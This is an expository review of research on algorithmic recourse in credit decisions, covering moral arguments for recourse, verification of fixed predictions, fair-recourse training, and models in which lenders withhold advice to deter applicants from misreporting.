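On this argument, a person can plan around a refusal only if she knows what would lead to a different decision. She also needs some assurance of this in advance, because she would have little reason to begin a plan that takes years if any refusal could end it for good. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's definition of recourse therefore requires a dependable power to reverse decisions.

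Venkatasubramanian and Alfano explain the value of recourse with an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people value some goods because they remain available when circumstances change. For example, people think more of a friend who helps even when it is inconvenient than of a fair-weather friend. Recourse is a good of this kind because it protects people against refusals that may never happen. Long-term planning and trust are essential to a good life and depend on recourse, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano conclude that decision-making systems should automatically send suggested actions to the people they turn down.

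The argument for recourse also has a version for readers who prefer Immanuel Kant's ethics to Pettit's theory, which judges things by their consequences. In that tradition, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. Both require long-term planning, so respect for dignity is also a reason to provide recourse.

### What follows from it

The argument gives good reason to think that applicants need recourse, but not that they will get it, since people often need things that nobody gives them. Even to conclude that a particular bank ought to provide recourse, we need another premise about who has to meet the need and how much of a burden they should accept. For example, most people need a job to carry out their long-term plans, but it doesn't follow that any particular employer owes them one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano write mainly about how society should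 design its systems, and say little about what a decision-maker would lose by following their advice.

The argument also supports telling people how decisions are made more directly than it supports giving them individual recommendations. If the bank in the loan example published its formula, the applicant could work out that she needs to pay off $6,000 and plan as well as if the bank had sent her a recommendation. A personal recommendation would be more useful if the model were too complicated to work through by hand.

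Venkatasubramanian and Alfano do not think that every rejected applicant should get a recommendation either. They give the example of someone whose eyesight is too poor for a pilot's licence and who could qualify only through risky surgery. Recommending the surgery would suggest that he alone is to blame if he doesn't have it. They propose a limit on cost, above which the letter to the applicant would state that recourse does not seem feasible and describe the easiest route only as information. They add that if many people were above the limit, this would indicate a need for wider reform.

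Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also argue that society can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time. This is their reply to the objection that recourse is a distraction, because if people's lives were less precarious, a single refusal would do less damage and they would have less need to reverse it. Advice about how to qualify may even add to the burden on disadvantaged people, who are likely to need recourse most often and have the least time and money to pursue it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also point out that some people already have recourse. The rich can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket, and the powerful can use private contacts to get a child into a prestigious university.

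The second reply is only partly convincing, because a parent who uses contacts gets around the rules, whereas a recommendation tells an applicant how to meet them. The examples do show that some people can already reverse decisions that others have to accept, so leaving things as they are would not be neutral. But the objection about money remains, since someone who can't find $400 in an emergency will struggle to follow advice to pay off $6,000. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest letting relatives or appointed representatives pursue recourse for people who can't do it themselves, which would help with the paperwork but not with the debt.

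Huang and Grote point out that recourse presumes the original decision was sound, which leads to another criticism. A reliable path to approval lets people plan around even an unfair rule. If a bank's model penalised applicants for living in a poor neighbourhood, telling them to move would make the system more predictable but no fairer. So people's need to plan can't be the only thing that matters in how institutions should treat those they refuse.

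Ustun and colleagues, whose paper did most to establish the subject, had been more cautious before the moral argument appeared, and didn't take provision for granted. They argued that models should provide recourse wherever equal opportunity laws apply, and that policymakers should treat recourse as a goal in its own right instead of relying on transparency rules. By "provide", however, they meant that recourse should exist, which a bank could check through regular audits or by computing a list of possible changes for each person it refused. An empty list would mean that the person had no recourse. They treated whether to give the lists to consumers as a separate question, and warned that doing so could cause harm.

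Research from 2020 by Umang Bhatt and colleagues provides some evidence of how organisations use explanations of their models in practice. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues cite it to show that organisations want to use counterfactual explanations, partly because they are easy to understand. Olckers and Walsh cite it to show that organisations rarely share explanations with the people their decisions affect, and that engineers mostly use them internally. These findings are compatible, but the second is more relevant to whether an applicant will hear from the bank, and it counts against the assumption that recourse will be provided.

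### Who first questioned the assumption?

Chen and colleagues write that much of the literature considers cases where recourse is "guaranteed to be provided out of ethical consideration", and cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano for the ethics. This conflates the claim that systems should give people recourse with the prediction that banks will provide it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano made only the first claim, and they made it because many people lack recourse.

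Saying that researchers assume recourse will be provided also makes the technical papers sound more committed to that assumption than most of them needed to be. A method for computing recommendations works equally well whether or not the bank gives them to applicants. The assumption matters when someone claims that such a method will help applicants or increase their trust, because neither can happen if applicants never see the recommendations. Olckers and Walsh more carefully describe the field as having concentrated on generating recommendations.

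Chen and colleagues believe their 2025 paper was the first to challenge the assumption, but Olckers and Walsh had made the same challenge more than two years earlier. In the abstract of their paper, first posted in January 2023, they ask whether the decision-maker has an incentive "to offer recourse to all rejected applicants". They concluded that this is so only in extreme cases, for instance when nobody can manipulate the process, and they gave manipulation as a reason for withholding recourse. They acknowledged the moral arguments for universal recourse and treated the decision-maker's incentives as a separate question.

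In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe the earlier paper by Olckers and Walsh as similar to their own because it also studies when offering recourse is in the decision-maker's interest. They say it differs by using a simple model in which an applicant's profitability never changes. In Chen and colleagues' model, applicants can improve, so the lender can gain from giving advice. The lender may still withhold it, because applicants could share it with others who would use it to misreport. This is a substantial addition, but Olckers and Walsh had already questioned whether lenders would provide recourse.

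A 2021 paper by Keegan Harris and colleagues, which Olckers and Walsh discuss, had already treated disclosure as a choice. It uses an economic theory of how people with private information influence others by choosing what to reveal. Harris and colleagues compared what a decision-maker gains by revealing its whole model, revealing part of it through recommendations, or revealing nothing. Their main result was favourable to recourse, since recommendations can sometimes benefit the decision-maker far more than either alternative. But a decision-maker that compares these options will give recommendations only when it benefits from them. Chen and colleagues nevertheless include the 2022 version of this paper in their list of works on guaranteed recourse, which is hard to reconcile with Olckers and Walsh's description of it.

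The doubts developed gradually, from a brief caveat by Ustun and colleagues to a model of which applicants a self-interested decision-maker would leave without advice. This work was theoretical and drew on little information about how real lenders behave. In the first version of their paper, Olckers and Walsh wrote that recourse was so rare in practice that they could only guess what would make it hard to manipulate. They added their account of Apple's credit card programme in a later version.

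## Is there always an action to recommend?

Some applicants cannot reach the threshold by any combination of changes open to them, so even a bank that wanted to advise them would have nothing to recommend. The pensioner whose fixed income left him two points short is one example. This can happen when a model relies on features that can't change, and the features that can change have too little weight or can't move far enough to make up the difference.

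### A default that nothing can offset

Suppose the bank takes 15 points off the score of anyone who has failed to repay a loan in the past:

0.5 × income − debt − 15 × default ≥ 12

Here default is 1 for someone with a past default and 0 for everyone else. The applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $14,000 defaulted four years ago, so she scores 20 − 14 − 15 = −9. She can't undo the default, but paying off everything she owes would add 14 points. If she could also raise her income by up to $6,000, that would add at most another 3. Her best possible score is 8, which is four points too low.

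With no debt and an income of $54,000 she would qualify, so the answer depends on how much more she could realistically earn. Ustun and colleagues proved that a linear model with at least one changeable feature gives everyone recourse if the features have no limits, because a large enough income outweighs anything else. Once the features have limits, a single unchangeable feature can leave some people without recourse. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) extends both results to models that predict from labelled examples supplied with each new case. If the limits are too tight, a program will miss recourse that exists. If they are too loose, it may recommend that someone earning $50,000 earn $1 million. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits, since absurd demands show up in an audit as very high costs.

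A model can leave people with no action that would change its decision, even when it is as accurate as the data allow. Kothari and colleagues give the example of a lender with records of 150 borrowers, showing only whether each had applied before and whether they were 60 or older. Of the 42 for whom both were true, 27 did not repay, so the most accurate rule refuses everyone in that group. Nobody can leave the group, because people can't get younger or erase an earlier application. The rule therefore permanently excludes 15 people who would have repaid. The lender is also unlikely to discover its mistake, because it sees repayments only from people it approves.

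### No action, or none found?

A program may return no recommendation because its search missed one that exists. DiCE, one of the methods in the comparison by Ahmed and colleagues, responds to a failed search by suggesting that the user try different settings. A bank can't tell from that message whether the applicant has no route to approval or the program missed one.

Kothari and colleagues developed recourse verification to check whether an applicant has recourse. Their program tries to list every profile the applicant could reach, called the reachable set, and runs the model on each one. If the model accepts any of them, the applicant has recourse. If the list is complete and the model rejects every profile, she has a fixed prediction. If the list is incomplete and contains no accepted profile, the program cannot determine whether she has recourse.

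For the applicant with the default, suppose debt and income change in steps of $1,000. She can repay anything from nothing to $14,000, which gives 15 options, and earn up to $6,000 more, which gives seven. Her reachable set has 15 × 7 = 105 profiles. The highest score among them is 8, so the program can certify that she has no recourse. The bank can use the same set to check any other model it is considering, because the set depends only on what she can do.

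Kothari and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three public credit datasets. They imposed only rules that apply to everyone, such as that age cannot decrease. The table shows the share of refused applicants who had no recourse.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
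| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

Logistic regression is a linear method, while random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees. No method was best on all three datasets, and even two models of the same kind can differ widely. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports the same figures for logistic regression and random forests, but different ones for XGBoost: 53.1% on HELOC, 11.8% on German and 11.5% on Give Me Some Credit. All these percentages are minimums, because many applicants face personal limits that the general rules leave out.

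Ordinary search methods gave very different results. For the XGBoost model on the HELOC data, DiCE found no action for 42.7% of refused applicants, although about half of those applicants had a feasible one. It gave impossible recommendations to another 42.1%, leaving only about 15% with advice they could follow. The impossible recommendations broke rules that link features, for example by lengthening someone's account history without making them older. Ustun and colleagues' method can prove that no action exists, but only under the rules it can represent. Because it handles each feature separately, it gave impossible advice to 41.1% of those refused by the linear model. Without a proper feasibility check, a method can appear to have high coverage because it recommends things people can't do.

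### Checking continuous features and whole groups

Listing every profile works only when features take a limited number of values. For other cases, *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) draws random profiles from those the applicant could reach. If the model refuses all of them, that is evidence that few feasible changes would succeed. Concluding that fewer than 1% would succeed, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, requires 299 refusals and no acceptances.

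A failed sample does not prove that no action exists. Suppose the applicant with the default could earn up to $14,000 more. She would then have 15 × 15 = 225 reachable profiles, and exactly one would qualify, the one in which she clears all her debts and earns the full $14,000. A random sample of 299 draws would miss it about a quarter of the time. A bank should therefore search harder after a failed sample before telling her that she has no route.

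Both approaches check people one at a time, so a bank may learn about an excluded group only when its members apply. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead search for ranges of feature values within which nobody has recourse. In the example, anyone with a default whose income can't rise above $46,000 scores at most 23 − 15 = 8, even with no debt. This calculation covers everyone in the group, including people who have never applied. For linear models, their program finds such groups automatically, proves that nobody in them has recourse, and needs no data about individuals.

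Cheon, Stewart and colleagues compared their method with checking only the people in the training data. On the HELOC data, the simpler check wrongly indicated that everyone had recourse in 37.4% of the groups they examined. They also applied their method to a published score that Pennsylvania developed to estimate whether offenders would commit another crime. The score could never rate a male defendant under 21 as low risk, whatever his criminal record. They point out that this had gone unnoticed despite periodic outside audits of the score.

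### Training a model to leave more people a route

A better search can find a route only if the model allows one. Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, therefore change how the model itself is trained. They propose three principles:

- **Reliability:** people who carry out a recommendation and return to the same decision-maker should consistently get the favourable outcome.
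- **Accessibility:** a high proportion of those refused should have a recommendation they can realistically carry out.
- **Fairness:** the system should treat people consistently regardless of race, gender and other sensitive attributes.

For reliability, they use recommendations computed with a structural causal model, which account for the side effects of each action. The training method deals with the other two principles. It gives each person a burden between 0 and 1. Anyone the model accepts has a burden of 0, and anyone it refuses without a feasible recommendation has a burden of 1. For someone with a recommendation of cost c, the burden is

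(e^(c/λ) − 1) / (e^(c/λ) + 1)

where λ sets how quickly the burden grows. With their setting of 0.1, a cost of 0.1 gives a burden of 0.46 and a cost of 0.3 gives 0.91. The cost measures each change as a fraction of that feature's range in the data, adds up the fractions and divides by the number of features that people can act on.

The method also estimates what each person's record would have looked like if they had belonged to the other group, for example if a woman had been a man. If her burden is 1 and her male counterpart's is 0.46, her excess burden is the difference, 0.54. If her burden is lower than his, her excess burden is zero.

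Training then minimises the sum of prediction errors, average burden, average excess burden, and the difference in excess burden between groups. This difference is calculated separately for people who should be accepted and people who should be refused. A model could eliminate all burden by accepting everyone, so Boxer and Neill add a further penalty for accepting people who should be refused.

Recommendations change whenever the model does, so the program can't use the usual way of calculating how to improve the model. Instead, it shifts all the model's weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, recomputes the recommendations each time, and moves the weights towards the better result. It does this for 12 hours, repeatedly starting afresh, and keeps the best model.

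### How equal cost can hide unequal access

Earlier work on fair recourse often compared the average cost of recommendations between groups. Boxer and Neill trained a model on simulated mortgage applications to minimise both its errors and this difference in cost, then plotted its decisions for 200 people. The average costs were almost equal, but women had much less access to recourse. Their coverage was 30% lower than men's among applicants who should have been refused, and 24% lower among those who should have been accepted. The model also refused 90% of the women who should have been accepted, compared with 70% of the men.

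The average cost doesn't show this because it includes only people who have a recommendation. Suppose a bank refuses ten men and ten women. All ten men have recommendations with a cost of 0.1, but only four of the women do, and the other six have none. The average cost is 0.1 for both groups, although most of the women have no way to get approved. The figures can even look fairer when someone loses her recommendation. If three women have recommendations with costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, their average is 0.2. If the third woman loses her only recommendation, the average falls to 0.1 and matches the men's.

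Comparing everyone who was refused also mixes correct refusals with mistaken ones. A model might equalise the burden of recourse between women who should have been accepted and men who should have been refused.

Boxer and Neill compared their method with several others on the simulated mortgages, German credit records and data about first-year law students. The groups were men and women in the first two datasets and Black and white students in the third. The table gives averages over 50 runs for a small neural network. Balanced error is the average of the error rates for people who should be accepted and for people who should be refused. A coin toss would give 0.5.

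| Data | Training goal | Coverage | Coverage gap (percentage points) | Average cost | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mortgages | Accuracy | 65.3% | 20.3 | 0.089 | 0.514 |
| | Accuracy and equal cost | 77.1% | 11.7 | 0.089 | 0.511 |
| | Boxer and Neill's method | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.511 |
| German credit | Accuracy | 97.5% | 1.4 | 0.083 | 0.408 |
| | Accuracy and equal cost | 95.7% | 3.1 | 0.078 | 0.414 |
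| | Boxer and Neill's method | 99.3% | 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.429 |
| Law school | Accuracy | 76.6% | 50.7 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| | Accuracy and equal cost | 68.1% | 93.1 | 0.149 | 0.419 |
| | Boxer and Neill's method | 100% | 0.0 | 0.119 | 0.450 |

Their method had the highest coverage and lowest average cost on all three datasets, though the gain in coverage on the German data was not statistically significant. Equalising cost went badly wrong on the law school data, where nearly all the refused students in one racial group had a route to acceptance and almost none in the other did.

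Most of the gain in coverage came from reducing burden. On the law school data, a model trained only for accuracy and low burden reached 98.5% coverage. However, the rate at which it wrongly accepted people still differed by 65 percentage points between the racial groups, compared with 12 points under the full method.

These results are weaker evidence about real lending. On the simulated mortgages, all the models did about as badly as a coin toss, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a useful model would lose with near-complete coverage. On the law school data, balanced error rose from 0.414 to 0.450. In both credit settings, the rules treat age as something an applicant can increase, so waiting to get older counts as a recommendation. The method also needs a correct causal model, which a bank is unlikely to have.

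### What can an honest bank do?

If verification shows that no action would get an applicant approved, the bank should tell her, but common ways of explaining refusals don't reveal this. Lenders often choose the reasons they give with programs such as SHAP and LIME, which rank features by their contribution to the decision. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun tested both on the HELOC data, listing four features for each refused applicant. With a logistic regression model, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no feature that the applicant could change on its own to win approval. Applicants whose predictions no action could change also got lists, which could lead them to spend months on changes that were bound to fail.

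Cheon, Friedler and Ustun propose ranking features by the share of possible changes to each that would succeed. Without the default, the applicant in the example could repay any of 14 amounts from $1,000 to $14,000, and nine would be enough, so debt scores 9/14, or 0.64. With the default, debt and income both score zero. If every feature scores zero, either she has no recourse or she must change several features together, so the bank still has to check which.

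For fixed predictions, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the model's developers or a regulator. The alert is sensible, but withholding the explanation could hurt the applicant. If the default belongs to someone else with the same name, she can correct the record only if she knows that it counted against her. A better letter would tell her that the default was decisive, that no feasible change to her debt or income would be enough at present, and where to appeal.

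The bank could also offer a human review. A reviewer might learn that she defaulted because of a hospital bill and has paid every loan on time since. The review would help only if the reviewer could consider facts that the model leaves out and had the authority to overrule it.

Neither step helps the next applicant in the same position, so the bank should also consider changing the model. The bank can find the cause by relaxing one rule at a time and checking whether people gain recourse. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues did this with a model they trained on New York records to predict reoffending. Of the defendants predicted to reoffend, 17.3% would have got the same prediction even with their past arrests cleared, mainly because of their age at release and a record of drug abuse.

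In the loan example, cutting the penalty for a default from 15 points to 11 would give the applicant a route to approval, though she would have to clear all her debts and earn $6,000 more. Counting only defaults from the past five years would help her more, because the penalty would disappear in a little over a year and paying off $6,000 would then be enough. Sometimes the bank can choose a different model. On the HELOC data, Kothari and colleagues found that XGBoost and random forests were about equally accurate, but XGBoost left fewer refused applicants without recourse.

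Other changes may make the model less accurate, since a past default can be a good predictor of another. Ustun and colleagues note that features people can't change can also protect a model against manipulation. An applicant may be able to overstate her income, but she can't easily hide a default on her credit record.

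## Why might a lender withhold recourse to prevent misreporting?

A lender may withhold a recommendation because other people could use it to lie. Suppose the bank tells the applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $14,000 that she would qualify if she owed $8,000, and she posts this on an online forum. Another applicant who earns the same but owes $18,000 can now claim to owe $8,000 without repaying anything. If the bank can't check the figure, it will lend to someone it would otherwise have refused.

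Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem and presented it at AISTATS, a machine learning conference, in May 2025. They ask which rejected applicants a lender would advise if it cared only about its own results. Applicants already share information, and Chen and colleagues cite GradCafe, a website about graduate school admissions, and the loan platform LendingClub as places where people can see other applicants' details.

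### The order of events

The model has four steps:

1. The bank trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible and applies it to all the applicants at once. The applicants don't know how it works.
2. Everyone the bank rejects asks for a recommendation. The bank computes the easiest one for each person, then chooses whom to answer.
3. Each person the bank accepted or advised makes a profile public with probability p. For someone with a recommendation, this is the profile she would have after following it.
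4. The rejected applicants see the public profiles. Each of them improves, copies a public profile or does nothing.

The bank cannot control what people share in step 3, so it can limit what becomes public only by answering fewer people in step 2.

Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and the model measures effort on the same scale. Let c_R be the cost of carrying out the recommendation and c_M the cost of copying the most convenient public profile. An applicant who has a recommendation

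- improves if c_R is less than both c_M and 1,
- copies if c_M is less than both c_R and 1,
- does nothing if both costs are 1 or more.

Someone whose cost is 0.6 to improve and 0.5 to copy will therefore copy, but would have improved if there had been no suitable profile to copy. An applicant without a recommendation can only copy or do nothing, which is a severe restriction because a real applicant might pay down her debts without being told to. Chen and colleagues relax this restriction when they measure results by letting applicants work honestly towards any profile that has become public.

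### What the bank gains and loses

The bank chooses whom to answer so as to maximise

true positives − false positives

True positives are people the lender accepts who repay, and false positives are people it accepts who default. Chen and colleagues count each repaid loan as a gain of 1 and each default as a loss of 1. Accepting someone who repays with probability q is therefore worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above 0.5.

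An applicant who improves takes on the repayment chance of her new profile. If the classifier is better than guesswork, the profiles it accepts have a repayment chance of at least 0.5, so on average the bank doesn't lose from her improvement and usually gains. An applicant who copies keeps his old repayment chance of 0.5 or less, so on average the bank doesn't gain and usually loses. Chen and colleagues prove both statements. The bank may still do worse by giving good advice, because the advice can reach people other than the applicant who asked for it.

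Let A be the applicant who owes $14,000 and B the one who owes $18,000. If A pays off $6,000, her chance of repaying the new loan will be 0.7, so answering her is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. B's chance is 0.2, so accepting him costs the bank 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose B will copy A's profile if he sees it, nobody else will, and the profile becomes public with probability 0.7. The expected value of answering A is

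0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.4 − 0.42 = −0.02

so the bank stays silent. If the probability were 0.5, the value would be 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the bank would answer. The two outcomes balance at a probability of two thirds. A would have been a good customer in either case, but whether she hears from the bank depends on how much applicants talk to each other and on what a stranger would do with the information.

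Withholding recourse helps the bank only if it leaves B with nothing to copy. Suppose the bank expects an accepted borrower with an income of $40,000 and debts of $8,000 to post his details anyway. B will copy those, so the bank will lose 0.6 whether or not it answers A, and it gains the full 0.4 by answering. Chen and colleagues consider recommendations more dangerous than the profiles of accepted borrowers because recommendations lead to profiles just over the threshold. These are usually closer to rejected applicants' own profiles, and so easier for them to imitate.

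In the calculation, a default loses as much as a repaid loan earns, but a bank can lose most of a loan to a default and earns only interest on a repaid one. Suppose a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns. B's false claim then costs the bank 3 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.2. Even an applicant who would repay with probability 0.9 is worth only 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the bank would answer her only if the chance of disclosure were below about 27%. A lender with these costs would have a much stronger reason to stay silent than the lender in the model.

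### Choosing among many applicants

A bank has many rejected applicants, and the profiles they make public may tempt some of the same people. Suppose one recommendation would attract B and D if it became public, another would attract D and E, and a third would attract F and G. The first and second together would attract three people, because D is counted only once, while the first and third would attract four. The bank therefore can't score each recommendation separately and pick the best ones. If it wanted to answer ten applicants out of 100, it would have about 17 trillion combinations to choose from.

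Chen and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. They show that it includes a problem already known to be hard, that of choosing a fixed number of groups so that as few people as possible belong to any of them. Here each group is the people who would copy a particular recommendation. The bank's problem remains hard even if the bank knows that every recommendation will become public.

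They also state that the bank's utility is submodular, meaning that each additional recommendation adds less the more the bank has already given. Methods exist for finding good approximate solutions to problems with this property. However, the proof covers only the harm from disclosure. An applicant needs just one profile to copy, so a second one does extra harm only if the first stayed private. With a disclosure probability of 0.7, one suitable recommendation gives B something to copy 70% of the time, and a second adds only 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points.

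If each additional answer adds less harm than the last, answering more people can become worthwhile. Suppose another applicant, C, is just like A. Both would improve if advised, and B would copy either one.

| Whom the bank answers | Gain from improvement | Chance that B copies | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.4 | 70% | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 91% | 0.546 | 0.254 |

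Answering only one of them loses money, but answering both is clearly profitable. The second answer adds more than the first, so the bank's utility isn't submodular in this example, although the harm is. A bank that judged each letter separately would send neither and miss the profit from sending both. The model therefore doesn't imply that a lender worried about misreporting should always say as little as possible, because if some of its advice is bound to leak, giving more may do little further harm.

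### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested the model on three datasets. The first covers law students, and the classifier predicts who will pass the bar exam on the first attempt. The second, Adult Income, contains census records, and the classifier predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The third covers credit defaults, but they call it German Credit while citing a study of credit card customers in Taiwan, so it isn't clear which data they used.

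They ran each experiment 100 times with different samples of people. In each run, random weights set how hard each feature was to change and how hard it was to fake. Each person with an accepted profile or a recommendation made it public with probability 0.7, and other probabilities gave similar results. The program used an approximate search to choose which recommendations to give, and simulated applicants then took the option that was easiest for them.

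As the bank gave recommendations to more people, the share of rejected applicants who improved generally fell, and the share who copied rose. This happened with logistic regression and with a more complex method based on decision trees. More recommendations gave more people an honest way to improve, but also more profiles to copy, and the second effect was stronger.

The paper's introduction also argues that withholding recommendations pushes people towards misreporting, which seems to contradict this result. Both effects can occur, but in different people. Under the choice rule, an applicant who gets no recommendation has no honest option, so he either copies someone else's profile or does nothing. But when the bank gives few recommendations, there are fewer profiles worth copying, for him or anyone else.

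Withholding recourse also raised what Chen and colleagues call the social cost, which is the extra effort rejected applicants need when they must aim for the easiest public profile instead of following their own recommendation. If the threshold is 12 and the lowest public profile scores 14, everyone who aims for that profile must gain two more points than necessary. In the loan example, that would mean paying off an extra $2,000 of debt.

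In Chen and colleagues' proofs about social cost, each applicant has only a score. The easiest recommendation for every applicant is therefore to reach the threshold, and the extra effort disappears as soon as one recommendation becomes public. The simulations with several features are more informative, because one person's recommendation may be of little use to another. Neither the proofs nor the simulations include the loss to people who give up because improving would be too hard for them.

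The effects also differed between social groups. Chen and colleagues compared white and non-white law students, men and women in the income data, and younger and older people in the credit data. White students, men and younger people were generally more likely to improve, or faced lower social costs. The simulated bank's choice of whom to answer can affect groups differently even if the bank does not aim to, because the groups start with different features and so need different amounts of effort to qualify.

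### Paying people to improve

Chen and colleagues suggest subsidies as a remedy. A third party, such as a government, would pay part of the cost of improvement, while copying would cost as much as before. Their examples are free courses in financial literacy and a US programme that gives small businesses loans and training. With a subsidy of α, an applicant pays only

(1 − α) × c_R

so a subsidy of 0 means no help and a subsidy of 1 makes improvement free.

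Suppose that in the earlier example B could copy A's profile at a cost of 0.5 or genuinely reach it at a cost of 0.8. Without help, he copies it. A subsidy of 0.5 reduces the cost of improving to 0.4, so he pays off his debts instead, and his chance of repaying rises to 0.7. If A's profile becomes public, the bank now gains 0.4 from B instead of losing 0.6. The value of answering A rises from −0.02 to 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.68, so the bank has good reason to answer her.

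The paper proves several results about what happens as the subsidy grows:

- More applicants improve.
- The social cost falls, and so does the difference in social cost between groups.
- The bank's utility rises, provided that improving and copying both get harder with distance and their cost curves cross only once.
- Above a certain level of subsidy, the difference between groups in the share of people who improve also falls. This result assumes that the bank rejected about the same number of people from each group.

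All these theorems assume a fixed set of public profiles. They describe how applicants respond to a subsidy, but don't prove that the bank will answer more applicants. The example with A and B shows how a subsidy could have that effect, but the result depends on the numbers. A subsidy of 0.3 would leave B with a cost of 0.56, so he would still copy, and the bank would still say nothing to A.

The theorem about social cost is also less useful as a measure of fairness than it sounds, because it compares the total cost to each group, not the cost per person. In the proof, the difference between groups depends on how many people the bank rejected from each, so a larger group can appear worse off even if every applicant faces the same extra cost.

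Small subsidies can widen the gap between groups in who improves. Suppose copying costs 0.5 for everyone, while improving costs 0.6 for one group and 0.9 for another. Without a subsidy, everyone copies. A 20% subsidy lowers the costs of improving to 0.48 and 0.72, so everyone in the first group improves and everyone in the second still copies. A 50% subsidy lowers them to 0.3 and 0.45, and everyone improves. In the simulations, the gap also grew and then shrank as subsidies increased. Chen and colleagues explain that a modest subsidy helps only people who were already close to being able to improve, most of whom belong to the advantaged group.

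The paper is unclear about how large a subsidy would have to be. It defines 1 as the largest possible subsidy, but when it discusses the gaps between groups, it calls values of 0.4 or less strong and values of 0.6 or more "less strong". The number there may be the share of the cost that the applicant still pays, as it is in one of the proofs. If so, a strong subsidy covers at least 60% of the cost. For the applicant who has to pay off $6,000, that would be at least $3,600 if money were the only cost.

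The paper leaves open who would pay for the subsidy and whether the benefits would justify the expense. A general subsidy also goes to people who would have improved without it. The main advantage of a subsidy over fines is that nobody has to find out who lied, so no honest applicant is punished by mistake. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023) considers checking some applicants' claims instead.

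### How realistic are the assumptions?

The argument for withholding recourse depends most on the assumption that the bank can't tell a true report from a false one. In the example with A and B, answering A would become worthwhile if the bank caught just one false claim in 20, because the expected loss would fall from 0.42 to 0.399. The margin is narrow because the original loss was small, but even limited checking can change the bank's decision. Lenders can compare many claims about debt with credit records and ask for payslips as evidence of income. Chen and colleagues expect a bank to prefer advising on features that are easy to verify.

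Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, set out four conditions that must all hold before disclosure seriously increases gaming. The model must rely on imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know. The disclosure must concern features that people can change enough to improve their chances. Changing them must be worth the effort and expense. And the changes must raise the score without making the person more suitable or showing more accurately how suitable they already are.

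Advice to pay off a debt that the bank can verify fails the last condition, because the only way to follow it is to reduce the debt. Advice to have more savings might meet all four conditions if the bank accepted a single statement as proof, since an applicant could borrow money from a relative for a day. A lender with a real concern about misreporting would have reason to withhold some recommendations, but not all.

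Cofone and Strandburg also point out that a strategic response can correct a model's mistake. Some people the bank rejects would have repaid, and if one of them copies an accepted profile, the bank gains a good customer. Chen and colleagues' result about copying holds on average, so it doesn't mean that every applicant who misreports would default.

The model also assumes that people lie only by copying profiles that have become public. Without that restriction, if false claims were impossible to check, B could declare that he owed nothing. He wouldn't need A's recommendation, because anyone can guess that a bank prefers low debts. The model's cost formula also penalizes larger lies more heavily. That would make sense if larger lies were more likely to arouse suspicion, but then the bank must have some ability to detect them. Recommendations are more useful to a liar when it isn't obvious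 which change would help, for example if the bank's model scores people with three credit cards above those with two or five.

The bank must also know, or estimate reasonably well, how hard it is for each applicant to improve and to lie. Chen and colleagues set these difficulties at random in their simulations, which shows that the pattern doesn't depend on one particular choice of values, but not that the values match those of real applicants. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) shows that researchers can measure such difficulties. It describes a field experiment in Kenya in which 1,557 people used a phone app designed to resemble those that offer small loans. The app decided how much money to give them based on how they used their phones, and the researchers estimated how hard it was for people to change that behaviour. A similar study of false claims in loan applications would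 be a much better guide than the simulations to whether A's bank should worry about B.

Finally, the model assumes that following a recommendation makes someone more likely to repay, but some actions raise a score without doing so. Avasarala and colleagues design the classifier and the recommendations together, using causal knowledge to favour actions that lead to real improvement. They find this substantially reduces the incentive to game the classifier and improves its predictions. Their method would deal with actions that people really take but that don't help them repay, though it wouldn't stop B from lying about a debt, because debt does affect his ability to repay.

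### Does secrecy reduce misreporting?

Chen and colleagues' bank trains its classifier as though everyone told the truth, then tries to limit the damage from misreporting by staying silent. A bank could instead expect some misreporting and make its rule stricter. Suppose every applicant can hide up to $4,000 of debt, which adds at most four points to their score. A bank that wants applicants with a true score of at least 12 can then require 16. If applicants know the rule, the bank accepts exactly the people it wanted, because everyone with a true score of 12 or more can reach 16 by hiding debt and nobody else can.

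This arrangement would fail if the bank kept its threshold secret. An applicant with a true score of 13 who didn't know it might report her debts honestly, and the bank would refuse her. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the difference in prediction error between a secret and a public classifier the "price of opacity". They give a condition under which it is positive, meaning that the decision-maker makes fewer mistakes by revealing the classifier. But the arrangement works only if good applicants lie, and it penalises those who refuse to.

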